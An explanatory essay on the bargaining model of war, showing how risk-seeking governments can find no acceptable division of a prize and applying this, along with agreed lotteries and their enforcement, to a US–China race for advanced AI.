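# Risk-seeking, ambiguity and the choice to gamble on advanced AI rather than settle

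## When two states should settle rather than fight

The bargaining model of war is a political science theory of why states fight when they could negotiate. Its central result is that if two states have the same beliefs about how a war would go, and neither likes to gamble, they can always find a division of what they dispute that both prefer to war. Political scientists developed the model with territory in mind, but the same question now arises over artificial intelligence (AI). Some analysts believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, could dominate all others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that this prospect could set off intense competition between the United States and China.

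Suppose the two governments agree that the United States has a 60 per cent chance of winning such a contest, and both expect it to be expensive and dangerous. According to the bargaining model, they should share control of the technology instead. Yet one or both might still prefer the contest, even knowing the odds.

A *fight* here means any costly contest with an uncertain outcome, such as a war, an attack on a rival's AI programme or an all-out race to build advanced AI first. A *settlement* is an agreed division of what is in dispute, reached without a fight.

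### Fearon's model

The standard version of the model comes from *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight instead of agreeing on a division beforehand. Both sides suffer losses in a war, so both would have been better off reaching the same final division without fighting.

Two states, A and B, dispute an issue represented by a scale from 0 to 1, where A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. In Fearon's illustration x is a proportion of territory; in the AI case it could stand for A's share of control over advanced systems. Each state has a utility function, which assigns each share a number for how much the state values it, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. If the states fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting also reduces A's utility by cA and B's by cB, both greater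 than zero. War is therefore a *costly lottery*, with an expected utility of p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B.

The expected payoffs from fighting, p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B, add up to less than 1, whereas a settlement leaves the full 1 to divide. If both states are risk-neutral, a share x is worth exactly x to A, so A prefers a settlement to fighting whenever x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently when x is less than p + cB. The *bargaining range* therefore runs from p − cA to p + cB, and its width is cA + cB. If A would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.15, both states would do better under any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 than by fighting. If A were stronger, the range would move up without narrowing, so A would get a better deal, but its strength would not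 by itself lead to war.

The cost terms measure costs relative to the value of winning. Damage worth 20 is a cost of 0.2 when the prize is worth 100, but only 0.02 when the prize is worth 1,000. Governments that regard control of advanced AI as an enormous prize would therefore have a narrow bargaining range, though not an empty one.

In Fearon's own example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it, or each can pay $20 to go to war for a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, and neither should accept less than that. But any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon argues that the expected gain from war does not explain why states fight as long as a peaceful split offers both sides more, though earlier scholars had often treated such a gain as a sufficient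 explanation.

### What the result assumes

The argument depends on three assumptions: there is one true probability that A would win, and both states know this even if their estimates differ; neither state is risk-seeking; and the states can divide the issue as finely as they like.

Fearon grants that an issue that cannot be divided could in principle lead rational states to war, but he doubts that many issues are like this. Even when a dispute looks indivisible, as did the one over which prince should take the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War, states can usually add money or concessions on other matters, and in principle they could draw lots. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. When leaders cannot construct such a compromise, he argues, the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the issue itself.

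Given a choice between a certain half of the prize and an even chance of all or nothing, a *risk-averse* state prefers the certain half, a *risk-neutral* state is indifferent, and a *risk-seeking* state prefers the gamble. Fearon assumes that states are risk-averse or risk-neutral. He defends this by arguing that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, and he likens a leader who likes such gambles to a compulsive gambler.

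Under that assumption, both states always prefer at least one settlement to fighting. One such settlement gives A a share p of the prize and B the remaining 1 − p. A costless fight would give A the whole prize with probability p, and a risk-neutral or risk-averse state values the certain share at least as highly as that gamble. Since a real fight also costs cA, A strictly prefers the settlement. The same reasoning applies to B. Because fighting is costly for both, they would also choose settlements close to this one over fighting.

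Risk aversion widens the range of acceptable settlements because a risk-averse state dislikes the uncertainty of a fight as well as its cost, and will give something up to avoid it. Suppose each state's utility is the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the prize has half the utility of the whole. As in the $100 example, each side has an even chance of winning and fighting costs each 0.2. Fighting then has an expected utility of 0.3 for A, the same as a certain share of 0.09. The range runs from 0.09 to 0.91, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for risk-neutral states. If fighting cost nothing, the risk-averse range would still run from 0.25 to 0.75, while the risk-neutral range would shrink to a single point.

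### When the sides disagree about the odds

*Mutual optimism* is the best-known explanation of war that the model has to accommodate. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". In the $100 example, if each player feels sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 can give both of them that much.

More generally, suppose A puts its chance of victory at p and B puts its own at r. A will insist on at least p − cA and B on at least r − cB. These demands are incompatible when p + r − 1, the two sides' combined excess optimism, is greater than cA + cB, their combined costs of fighting. If the sides share the same beliefs, r equals 1 − p and the excess is zero, so the costs always outweigh it and mutual optimism cannot cause a war.

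It is less obvious why rational leaders would disagree. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same probability. A disagreement must then come from private information, something one side knows about its forces or its resolve that the other does not. Private information alone doesn't explain war, since both sides would gain by sharing what they know and finding a deal that avoids it. But states also have an incentive to misrepresent what they know, because they can bluff to get better terms or hide their strengths to keep a military advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but it could not have convinced the Russians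 by merely saying so, and explaining its plan of attack could have ruined the plan.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, show how such a situation can end in fighting. One state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. Suppose a strong opponent would win with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and war costs each side 0.1. Both types would accept an offer of 0.6, but only the weak type would accept 0.3. The state does best with the low offer whenever it thinks the chance of facing a strong opponent is below 60 per cent, and if the opponent turns out to be strong, there is war. With full information, the state would offer exactly what the opponent requires, and there would be no war. Slantchev and Tarar were replying to Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who had argued that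 mutual optimism cannot coherently explain war between rational states. They object that Fey and Ramsay relied on models in which either side can impose peace on an opponent who strictly prefers war. The objection seems sound. The two pairs disagree about wars under private information, but neither disputes the result for states that share all they know.

Fearon gives two main explanations of war. The first is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. The second is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. His chief example is preventive war against a rising power. Suppose the issue yields a benefit of 1 in every period, and states value each period at nine-tenths of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. B has an even chance of winning a war today, but from the next period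 A would win with probability 0.9. If B fights now at a cost of 0.5, it can expect 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If B waits, the most A can offer is everything today, which is worth 1. From then on A will demand 0.95 in each period, leaving B 0.05, a stream worth 0.45 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.45 to B, so it attacks, even though both sides know the odds and A would promise to demand less if the promise could be enforced.

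Both mechanisms matter for AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could each believe they have a good chance of winning. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the commitment problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. If the United States were on course for overwhelming superiority through AI, its rivals would have little reason to trust a promise not to threaten their survival, because the incentives that restrain Washington today might seem trivial once it had that superiority.

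The analysis below still assumes that both states hold the same beliefs about their chances, and drops Fearon's assumption about risk. Shared beliefs are an idealisation, but they make it possible to distinguish a government that gambles because it overrates its chances from one that judges them correctly and gambles anyway. The preventive war example shows that states can agree on every probability and still fight, so a clean test of risk attitudes must also assume that both sides would keep the settlement.

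### Risk and ambiguity

A state faces *risk* when it does not know which outcome will occur but knows how probable each one is. The 50 per cent chance of winning $100 is a case of risk, and so is every fight in Fearon's model.

A state faces *ambiguity* when it does not know the probabilities. It may know only that its chance of winning lies between 30 and 70 per cent. Two states can still hold common beliefs if both consider the same set of probabilities possible.

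### What counts as a fight over AI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states could be tempted to go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. Sabotage serves the second purpose. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe measures that escalate from espionage to covert sabotage and finally to physical attacks on data centres, which they consider probably unnecessary. In covert sabotage, insiders tamper with training data or with a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, while hackers quietly degrade the training.

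Such a campaign resembles the costly lottery in that it may fail, it harms both sides and it replaces a deal. But the prize for success may be only a delay, and a saboteur who is discovered may face retaliation from a nuclear-armed state. The model also leaves the loser of a fight with nothing, and Fearon himself doubts this would be true of AI. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to end vulnerability to nuclear attack. A nuclear-armed state that came second in the race would still be dangerous to invade.

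An all-out race resembles the war in the model in that both sides spend heavily, neither knows who will finish first, and the winner may be able to dictate terms. But unlike a war, which only destroys, a race may also create value. In the two-country model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the country that comes second also gains, because the technology spreads. Such gains matter because the proof requires fighting to be a net loss. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, loses 0.1 by racing, and gains 0.2 from new medicines and growth whoever wins. Each side then expects 0.6 from racing, and no division of 1 can give both that much. If a settlement brought the same medicines and growth, an equal split would be worth 0.7 to each side, and there would again be a range of settlements that both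 prefer to racing. Whether such a range exists therefore depends heavily on whether settling means developing AI jointly or giving it up.

But some dangers of a race fall on both sides. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call the loss of control over a superintelligent system a "public cost", since it threatens both the developer and its rival, and they assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. As a rough calculation, suppose catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If winning is worth 1, the risk adds 0.3 to each side's expected loss. In an even contest where that loss would otherwise be 0.1, the bargaining range widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, provided the settlement removes the danger. A government that stops alone does not remove it, because the rival's system could still escape control. Abraham and colleagues find that two countries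 with identical information can both keep accelerating even though slowing down together would leave both better off.

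## How risk-seeking removes the bargaining range

Fearon's proof that a settlement always exists depends on his assumption that states are risk-neutral or risk-averse, which makes a guaranteed share p of the prize worth at least as much to state A as a probability p of winning all of it. To a risk-seeking state, the guaranteed share is worth less, and if the difference is greater than the cost of fighting, the state would rather fight than accept that share. Two such states could agree on every probability and trust each other to keep a deal, yet find no division of the prize that both prefer to fighting.

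### Convex utility

O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, gives the example of a person who can have $100 for certain or an even chance of $200 or nothing. Preferring the gamble makes sense if the second $100 would add more to the person's utility than the first. The graph of utility against money is then *convex*, meaning that it gets steeper as the amount increases and lies below the straight line joining its two ends. At $100, the height of the line is the expected utility of the gamble, and the height of the curve is the lower utility of the certain $100.

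In a dispute between states, shares of the prize take the place of dollars. If x is A's share, a convenient choice is x^a for A's utility and (1 − x)^b for B's. An exponent of 1 makes a state risk-neutral, an exponent below 1 makes it risk-averse, and an exponent above 1 makes it risk-seeking, more strongly so as the exponent rises. If a is 2, A is strongly risk-seeking. Half the prize is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole, so it would give up a certain half for any chance above 25 per cent of winning everything. These exponents are meaningful only if there is a scale on which half the prize really is half, and such a scale is easier to define for territory than for power over AI.

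A risk-seeking state in this sense still chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility. Choosing to fight does not show that a state is risk-seeking, although O'Neill finds that international relations scholars often infer that it does. In Fearon's example of two players dividing $100, war is worth $30 to each. Even a risk-neutral player would go to war if it could get only $25 by negotiating.

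### What each side will accept

A fight leaves one side with everything and the other with nothing. Those outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0 whatever the exponents, so the fight is still worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. The exponents change only the value of compromises. The more risk-seeking a state is, the less it values any partial share.

A accepts a share x if x^a is at least p − cA. Taking the root of both sides, the least that A will accept is

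(p − cA)^(1/a).

B accepts if (1 − x)^b is at least 1 − p − cB. It must therefore keep a share of at least (1 − p − cB)^(1/b), and the most it will concede to A is

1 − (1 − p − cB)^(1/b).

If the smallest shares that A and B would accept add up to more than 1, no division will satisfy both states and the bargaining range is empty.

In an even contest where fighting costs each side 0.1, risk-neutral states would both accept any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If both exponents are 2, A demands at least the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63. B demands the same, so it will concede at most 0.37, and no split satisfies both. An equal split would be worth 0.25 to each state, while fighting is worth 0.4.

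Risk-seeking can also remove the bargaining range when the contest is uneven. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and the costs are 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B. Two risk-neutral states could settle on any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75. If both exponents are 2, A needs at least 0.71, but B will concede at most 0.5.

The mathematician Michael Mesterton-Gibbons reaches the same result with the same utility functions in his lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*. He gives one nation a 40 per cent chance of victory, sets each side's cost of fighting at 0.2, and varies the exponent that the two nations share. The bargaining range runs from 0.04 to 0.84 at an exponent of 1/2, which makes both nations risk-averse. It shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.6 when both are risk-neutral, and to between about 0.34 and 0.46 at an exponent of 3/2. It disappears at an exponent of about 1.77,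 and at 2 the first nation demands 0.45 while the second will concede only 0.37. Mild risk-seeking on both sides can therefore leave room for a settlement, because settling still avoids the costs of fighting.

### How costly the fight must be

In an even contest between two identical states, the bargaining range returns if the cost of fighting is high enough. With exponents of 2, the cost to each side must exceed 0.25. At 0.25, the fight is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to each state, the same as half the prize, so both are indifferent between fighting and an equal split. Above that cost they prefer the split. If fighting costs each of them 0.3, for instance, they can agree on any division that gives each state between 0.45 and 0.55 of the prize.

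For any shared exponent a, half the prize has a utility of 2^(−a) and the fight is worth 1/2 minus its cost. The range is therefore empty whenever each side's cost is below

1/2 − 2^(−a).

This threshold is zero for risk-neutral states, about 0.15 at an exponent of 1.5, and 0.375 at an exponent of 3. It approaches 0.5 as the exponent grows. At a cost of 0.5 the fight is worth nothing, so any state would settle, however risk-seeking it is.

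The power function is only a convenience here. Whatever the shape of their utility functions, two identical and evenly matched states have no settlement if half the prize is worth less to them than 1/2 minus the cost of fighting. This condition shows how risk-seeking the states must be to rule out a settlement. If fighting costs 0.1, each must prefer a 40 per cent chance of the whole prize, without the cost of fighting, to a certain half.

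| Cost of fighting to each side | Exponent above which the range is empty | Chance of everything worth as much as a certain half, at that exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.06 | 48% |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 1.74 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 25% |

When the costs of fighting are small, less convexity is enough to empty the bargaining range, because only those costs favour a settlement. A risk-seeking state weighs what it would save by not fighting against its preference for the gamble, so a weaker preference can outweigh a smaller saving. If fighting had no costs, any exponent above 1 would empty the range.

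The model measures costs relative to the value of winning, so a very large prize makes them small. At a cost of 0.02, an exponent just above 1.06 is enough to rule out a settlement. A government with that exponent is hard to tell from a risk-neutral one, since it would still choose a certain half of the prize over a 47 per cent chance of all of it. If Washington and Beijing both considered the costs of an AI race very small relative to the prize, a slight preference for gambling could leave them with no division that both would accept. The shared risk of catastrophe would make settling more attractive if a settlement removed that risk.

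The balance of power can also determine whether risk-seeking states have a bargaining range at all, whereas for risk-neutral states a shift in strength moves the range without narrowing it. When both exponents are 2 and the costs are equal, the range is empty if each side's cost is below p(1 − p). That threshold is 0.25 in an even contest and 0.24 when one side has a 60 per cent chance of winning, but only 0.09 when it has a 90 per cent chance. Risk-seeking states can usually settle when the contest is very lopsided, because the result is nearly certain and there is little to gamble on.

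### When only one side likes to gamble

One risk-seeking state can be enough to remove the bargaining range. Suppose that A has a utility exponent of 2, B is risk-neutral, and each has an even chance of winning. If fighting costs each side c, A demands a share of at least √(0.5 − c), while B will concede up to 0.5 + c. A settlement is possible only if c is at least about 0.118. At a cost of 0.1 to each side, A demands at least 0.63 and B concedes at most 0.60, so they cannot settle. At 0.15, they can agree on any share for A between 0.59 and 0.65.

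The threshold is less than half of the 0.25 needed when both states have an exponent of 2, because B now makes larger concessions to avoid the fight. A risk-averse B would concede even more. If its utility is the square root of its share and fighting costs each side 0.1, B will concede up to 0.84, well above the 0.63 that A demands. Even if fighting cost nothing, they could settle on a share for A between 0.71 and 0.75. A sufficiently cautious state can therefore reach a settlement with a gambler, but the gambler gets well over half the prize although the two are equally strong. This gives an ordinary state a reason to pretend to be a gambler, so states may also misrepresent their attitude to risk.

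When there is private information, risk-seeking can lead to war even if a bargaining range remains. Tarar (2022) shows that in this case even a small increase in either side's willingness to take risks raises the probability of war. A state that makes an offer without knowing its opponent's strength is gambling on whether the opponent will accept, before any gamble on war itself.

In Slantchev and Tarar's example, a risk-neutral state makes the low offer, which only a weak opponent would accept, whenever it puts the chance of a strong opponent below 60 per cent. A risk-seeking state with an exponent of 1.2 makes that offer up to about 71 per cent. This risk-seeking state and a strong opponent would still both prefer some divisions to war, since the state would accept a share as small as 0.26 and the opponent would let it keep up to 0.4.

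### Earlier theories and Fearon's exclusion

Risk-seeking had a larger role in theories before Fearon's. In *The War Trap* (1981), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued that war can be rational when both sides expect to do better by fighting than by remaining at peace. As O'Neill describes the original theory, it placed defeat, the status quo and victory at equal distances along a line, and it counted a leader as risk-averse if the utility of the status quo was higher than the average of the utilities of defeat and victory. O'Neill objects that the equal spacing is arbitrary. Splitting defeat into "losing badly" and "losing indecisively" could change the same leader's classification from risk-averse to risk-seeking.

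*The War Trap Revisited* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1985) built concave and convex utility into the theory, along with a measure of each nation's risk attitude. *A Continuous-Outcome Expected Utility Theory of War* (Morrow, 1985) extended the theory from a few outcomes to a continuous range. Fearon credits Morrow's version with introducing the idea of a bargaining range.

Before Fearon, Wagner (1984) argued in *War and Expected-Utility Theory* that the early theory did not follow from Bueno de Mesquita's own assumptions. Fearon objected that an expected gain from war does not explain war when a peaceful split would give both sides more. This objection defeats the early theory only if such a split exists, and for sufficiently risk-seeking states it does not.

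In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow found that, for typical values in their model, a rising state is more willing to fight when it is more risk-seeking and when war costs less. They also found that greater risk aversion generally makes the declining state resist for longer, but this result is less secure because it depends on the form of the utility function. In his lecture note *War and Power*, Mesterton-Gibbons replaced their utility function for state B, 1 − x^(1/b), with (1 − x)^b, and found that greater risk-seeking makes the declining state resist for longer, up to an exponent of about 1.41. He prefers his form because it treats two states with the same exponent alike, but he grants that another reasonable choice would restore the original result.

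Whether the bargaining range disappears depends less on such choices. In the even contest with costs of 0.1 and exponents of 2, switching to Kim and Morrow's function for B lowers the most B would concede only from 0.37 to 0.36.

Fearon likened risk-seeking leaders to compulsive gamblers because they would accept a series of gambles that would probably end up destroying both the state and the regime. He doubted that many leaders had ever had such preferences and named Hitler as a possible exception.

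Fearon's argument is stronger where gambles repeat, because a leader who stakes everything on five even contests in a row has about a 3 per cent chance of surviving them all. It gives less reason to exclude a leader who expects to face one decisive contest, as some people expect the race to advanced AI to be. It also doesn't show that a risk-seeking leader reasons badly. O'Neill calls Khrushchev risk-acceptant and Brezhnev risk-averse, and points out that neither description implies that one man was less rational than the other. Fearon offers a judgement on how common risk-seeking leaders are, but no data.

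Later work often excluded risk-seeking as a modelling convention. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) assumes that each further gain is worth no more to a state than the one before, which rules out convex utility. In this model, bargaining never breaks down when both states have complete information.

States with convex utility may reject every division of a perfectly divisible prize, even when they share all their information and would keep their promises. Bueno de Mesquita's earlier work shows this, but he later accepted Fearon's framework. In the review *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models*, he writes that war between states can arise rationally only from asymmetric information, a commitment problem or an indivisible good, which leaves out convex utility.

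### From an empty range to a fight

An empty bargaining range means that no division is acceptable to both states, but it does not by itself mean that they will fight. When A demands at least 0.63 and B will concede at most 0.37, both prefer fighting to any division that gives A a share between those figures. If A already holds more than 0.63, only B wants to fight, and if A holds less than 0.37, only A does. In Fearon's model one dissatisfied state is enough, because either can start a war alone. In Kim and Morrow's, war breaks out only if both are willing, so it would require A's current share to lie between 0.37 and 0.63. The two states might also agree to draw lots for the whole prize, which would give them the gamble they want without the losses from fighting.

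## Why an agreed lottery could replace the fight

Suppose two risk-seeking states agree to draw lots for the whole prize, with A getting everything with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. The draw is worth q to A and 1 − q to B, however convex their utilities are. Both states prefer it to a fight, which is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B, whenever q lies between

p − cA and p + cB.

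In the lottery, the limits on A's chance of winning the whole prize are the same as the limits on A's share when two risk-neutral states divide it. The range between these limits cannot be empty as long as fighting does some harm.

In the even contest with exponents of 2 and costs of 0.1, no division works because each state demands at least 0.63 of the prize. But a fair coin toss for the whole prize is worth 0.5 to each state, compared with 0.4 for fighting and 0.25 for an equal split. Both would accept any draw that gives A a 40 to 60 per cent chance of winning. In the uneven example, where A would win a fight with probability 0.6, the acceptable range is 50 to 75 per cent.

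A taste for gambling therefore does not by itself explain why states would accept the losses of war. In the forum post *Ambiguity causes conflict*, lotteries solve the problem of a prize that states cannot divide, yet extremely risk-seeking states always fight if those losses are small enough, even though the same lotteries would suit them too.

The odds of the draw have to reflect the balance of power. *Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and colleagues, 2014) models two rivals who can settle a dispute only with a fair coin, and predicts that well-matched rivals will use it but that a much stronger one will prefer to fight. A weighted draw would solve this. If A would win a fight with probability 0.9, at a cost of 0.1 of the prize's value, it would accept any draw that gave it more than an 80 per cent chance. The states must still agree on each side's chance of winning a fight,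 since two over-optimistic states would disagree about the odds of the draw just as they would about how to share the prize. A draw with known odds would also fail to satisfy a state that prefers unknown ones.

### Bargaining among gamblers

Bargaining theory also points to a lottery. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, consider two people who can share a dollar if they agree and get nothing otherwise. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for predicting or recommending a fair deal, selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For two risk-loving bargainers, this is a fifty-fifty lottery for the whole dollar, however risk-loving they are. A lottery that one person wins with probability q gives a product of q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half.

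If the two sides will fight unless they agree, A gains q − (p − cA) from the lottery and B gains (p + cB) − q. The product of these gains is largest when q is at the midpoint of the interval, which is 62.5 per cent in the uneven example.

Volij and Winter then replace expected utility with Menahem Yaari's theory, in which people value money in proportion to its amount but distort probabilities. Two risk-loving bargainers still end up with a random outcome, although the one who becomes more risk-loving now does worse. The case for a lottery therefore doesn't depend on convex utility, but the lottery's terms can depend on whether the liking for risk comes from how people value money or how they weigh probabilities.

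*Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (Lauzier, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for groups of any size. It defines a "jackpot" allocation as one where a single member always ends up with the whole total and the rest get nothing. If every member is strictly risk-seeking and the group has a randomising device such as a die, any other allocation could be changed to make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The group can replace each member's share with a chance of winning everything, where the chance equals the share. Someone who held a quarter gets a 25 per cent chance of the whole total, which has the same average but more risk, so a risk-seeker prefers it. Two risk-seeking states would therefore want to draw lots for the prize even if neither could attack the other.

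Lauzier and colleagues assume that the losers give up their shares. Among states with armies, that is the difficulty.

### The loser can still fight

Suppose A loses a fair coin toss in the even contest. If it hands over the prize, it gets nothing, whereas fighting is still worth 0.4. A would rather fight, and so would B if it had lost. Since both can foresee this before the toss, neither has reason to rely on the result.

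Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, bases a general argument on this. He starts with a territory that two states, A and B, cannot divide. If A would win a fight with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value, a fight is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. An agreement to award the territory at random with the same odds would be worth p to A and 1 − p to B. The reasoning extends to wars with many possible endings, because the states could draw lots among the same endings with the same probabilities and avoid the destruction. Powell credits Fearon with pointing out that it also covers risk-seeking states.

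Powell compares the draw to arbitration in a contract dispute. Two firms with about the same chances before an arbitrator as in court will prefer the arbitrator, who is cheaper. But arbitration is of little use if the loser can still go to court. Powell concludes that there is always some agreement that both states prefer to a destructive fight. An indivisible prize or a liking for risk leads to war only because the states cannot commit to that agreement. This leaves private information and commitment problems as the only two broad explanations.

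The reply holds for any draw that leaves the balance of power unchanged. Every draw ends in some division of the prize, and each state will respect the result only if its share is at least the minimum it would have accepted in bargaining. When the bargaining range is empty, no division gives both states that much, so at least one will prefer to fight whatever the result.

Two risk-neutral states in the same even contest need no enforcer, because an equal split is worth 0.5 to each and breaking it to fight is worth only 0.4. Risk-seeking rules out such self-enforcing settlements and leaves only agreements that somebody would have to enforce. It therefore causes war only when nobody can enforce the draw.

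Calling the result a commitment problem is correct but obscures the role of risk attitudes. Powell warns that the term is of little use as a catch-all label. In the cases he analyses most closely, which are preventive war, first-strike advantages and disputes over sources of military power, bargaining fails because power shifts quickly, whereas after a coin toss it fails because power has not shifted.

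Enforcement can be imperfect, but the penalty for breaking the agreement must exceed what the loser could gain by fighting, which is 0.4 for either state in the even contest. In the uneven example, the penalty would have to be at least 0.5 for A but only 0.25 for B, so the stronger state is harder to hold to a bad result. Britain could hardly have relied on Hitler, whom Fearon named as a possible risk-seeker, to honour a lost draw after he broke the Munich Agreement by occupying the rest of Czechoslovakia. Powell notes that Britain then became increasingly confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy.

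### Why a defeat binds

In the costly lottery, the outcome holds because the loser no longer has the means to resist. But in *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 (64 per cent) ended without total military victory for either side. They object that if states can make peace while the commitment problem remains, that problem cannot have caused the war.

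Their solution is that fighting changes what the states can credibly threaten. Destruction reduces the benefits of continuing the war, so peace can become stable even though both sides survive. A defeat therefore needs only to weaken the loser. Losing a coin toss would leave the loser's chance of winning a war at 50 per cent. If losing a war cut that chance to 10 per cent, and another war would cost 0.1, fighting again would be worth nothing.

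By the same count, most wars end without an outright winner, so war may not give gamblers the all-or-nothing result they want. As a rough calculation, suppose a war ends in an equal split 64 per cent of the time and each side wins outright 18 per cent of the time. With exponents of 2 and costs of 0.1, fighting is worth 0.18 + 0.64 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.24 to each state, slightly less than the 0.25 each would get by agreeing to the equal split at once. More lopsided endings would make war more attractive to them, and risk-seeking is most dangerous when both sides expect a decisive result.

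People sometimes accept losing a coin toss even when nobody enforces the result. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) had 198 students compete in pairs for a prize worth one dollar. Each could spend money to improve the chance of winning. Before the contest, a coin toss provisionally awarded the prize to one of them, and either could reject the result. In theory each player could expect to gain 25 cents from the contest, so a loser of the toss who cared only about money should always have rejected it. When every pair saw the toss automatically, losers accepted the result 58 per cent of the time. When the toss was optional and cost each player five cents, pairs used it only 26 per cent of the time, but losers then accepted the result 78 per cent of the time.

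These pairs played together for 30 rounds, so a player who accepted a loss could hope that the other would do the same later. A contest for lasting control of a territory or a technology may happen only once, and a government that accepted a loss would give up far more than a dollar.

### Lots, turns and small stakes

Fearon gives the example of Mafia bosses, who apparently avoided wars by drawing lots to allocate construction contracts among their families. He also imagines the rival candidates for the Spanish throne taking turns, with the Habsburg perhaps ruling three years for every one the Hohenzollern ruled.

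Taking turns can serve the same purpose as a lottery. If a state with an exponent of 2 judges each year separately, having everything in alternate years is worth half as much to it as always having everything, while a permanent equal split is worth only a quarter as much. But probably nobody thought to propose alternating kings, and Fearon thinks the idea would have broken too many conventions to work domestically. He adds that nationalism has made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was in the seventeenth century. Staking a province on a coin toss would presumably be even harder to defend at home.

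Taking turns also requires an enforcer, because the state holding the prize has to give it up on the agreed date. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) find this weakness in disputes between a patient state and an impatient one. A division that changed at a set date could leave both better off than war, but when the date came, the impatient state would fight to keep what it held. They think a weighted coin flip for an indivisible prize fails for the same reason.

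The Mafia's draws were probably easier to enforce because each contract was a small part of a continuing business. States could likewise split a prize into many small draws, so that the loser of any one gave up little. But wins and losses would then average out, which a gambler dislikes. Suppose the states replace one toss for the whole prize with two separate tosses for half each. Each state then has a 25 per cent chance of everything and a 50 per cent chance of half. With an exponent of 2, this is worth 0.375, already less than the 0.4 from fighting. A hundred tosses for 1 per cent each would be worth about 0.25, hardly more than an equal split.

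### An enforceable gamble over AI

A literal lottery over AI would give control of the most advanced systems to the United States or China at random. The loser would have to hand over or shut down its chips and models. Its researchers would still know how to build new ones, and its nuclear weapons would make it hard to coerce.

The two governments could instead agree now that the first country to build a system that passes a specified test will get most of the votes in a joint authority, or most of a shared stock of chips. The uncertainty of research would replace the coin toss. But strongly risk-seeking governments would accept only a very unequal split. With exponents of 2, costs of 0.1 and even chances, a deal that gave the winner 80 per cent would be worth 0.34 to each side, compared with 0.4 for fighting. The winner's share would have to exceed about 89 per cent before both preferred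 the deal.

Each country could also raise its chances by spending more, which would bring back the race and the danger of losing control of a system. The agreement would have to cap spending or computing power, and both governments would have to trust the test of whether a country had reached the milestone, although tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. The advantage of a milestone over a coin toss is that reaching it may make the winner stronger and leave the loser with less to gain by fighting. But if reaching the milestone would decide the balance of power even without an agreement, the agreement adds little.

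Computing power allows another kind of lottery, because it is both part of the prize and a means of competing for it. Suppose that each country's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the two countries' chips, and that they bet chips on a series of fair tosses until one holds them all. A country with 40 per cent of the chips then has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with everything if it keeps playing. A fight offers the same chance, but is worth only 30 per cent of the prize if it also does the country harm equal to 10 per cent. After losing a toss, the country therefore does better to hand over the stake than to fight, as long as the stake is less than 10 per cent of all the chips. The result is still all or nothing, however small the stakes, because play continues until one side has every chip. In this idealised case, the lottery needs no outside enforcement. Real power does not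 follow chips so closely, and a nuclear-armed country that had lost its last chip could still resist, but a lottery is easier to enforce if handing over the stake also weakens the loser.

Advanced AI might also enforce the result of a draw. The two governments could build a system together, inspect it, and give it control of their chips with instructions to carry out the result. The loser could not then easily back out. AI could also help inspectors find hidden data centres, though finding them would not by itself make a government comply.

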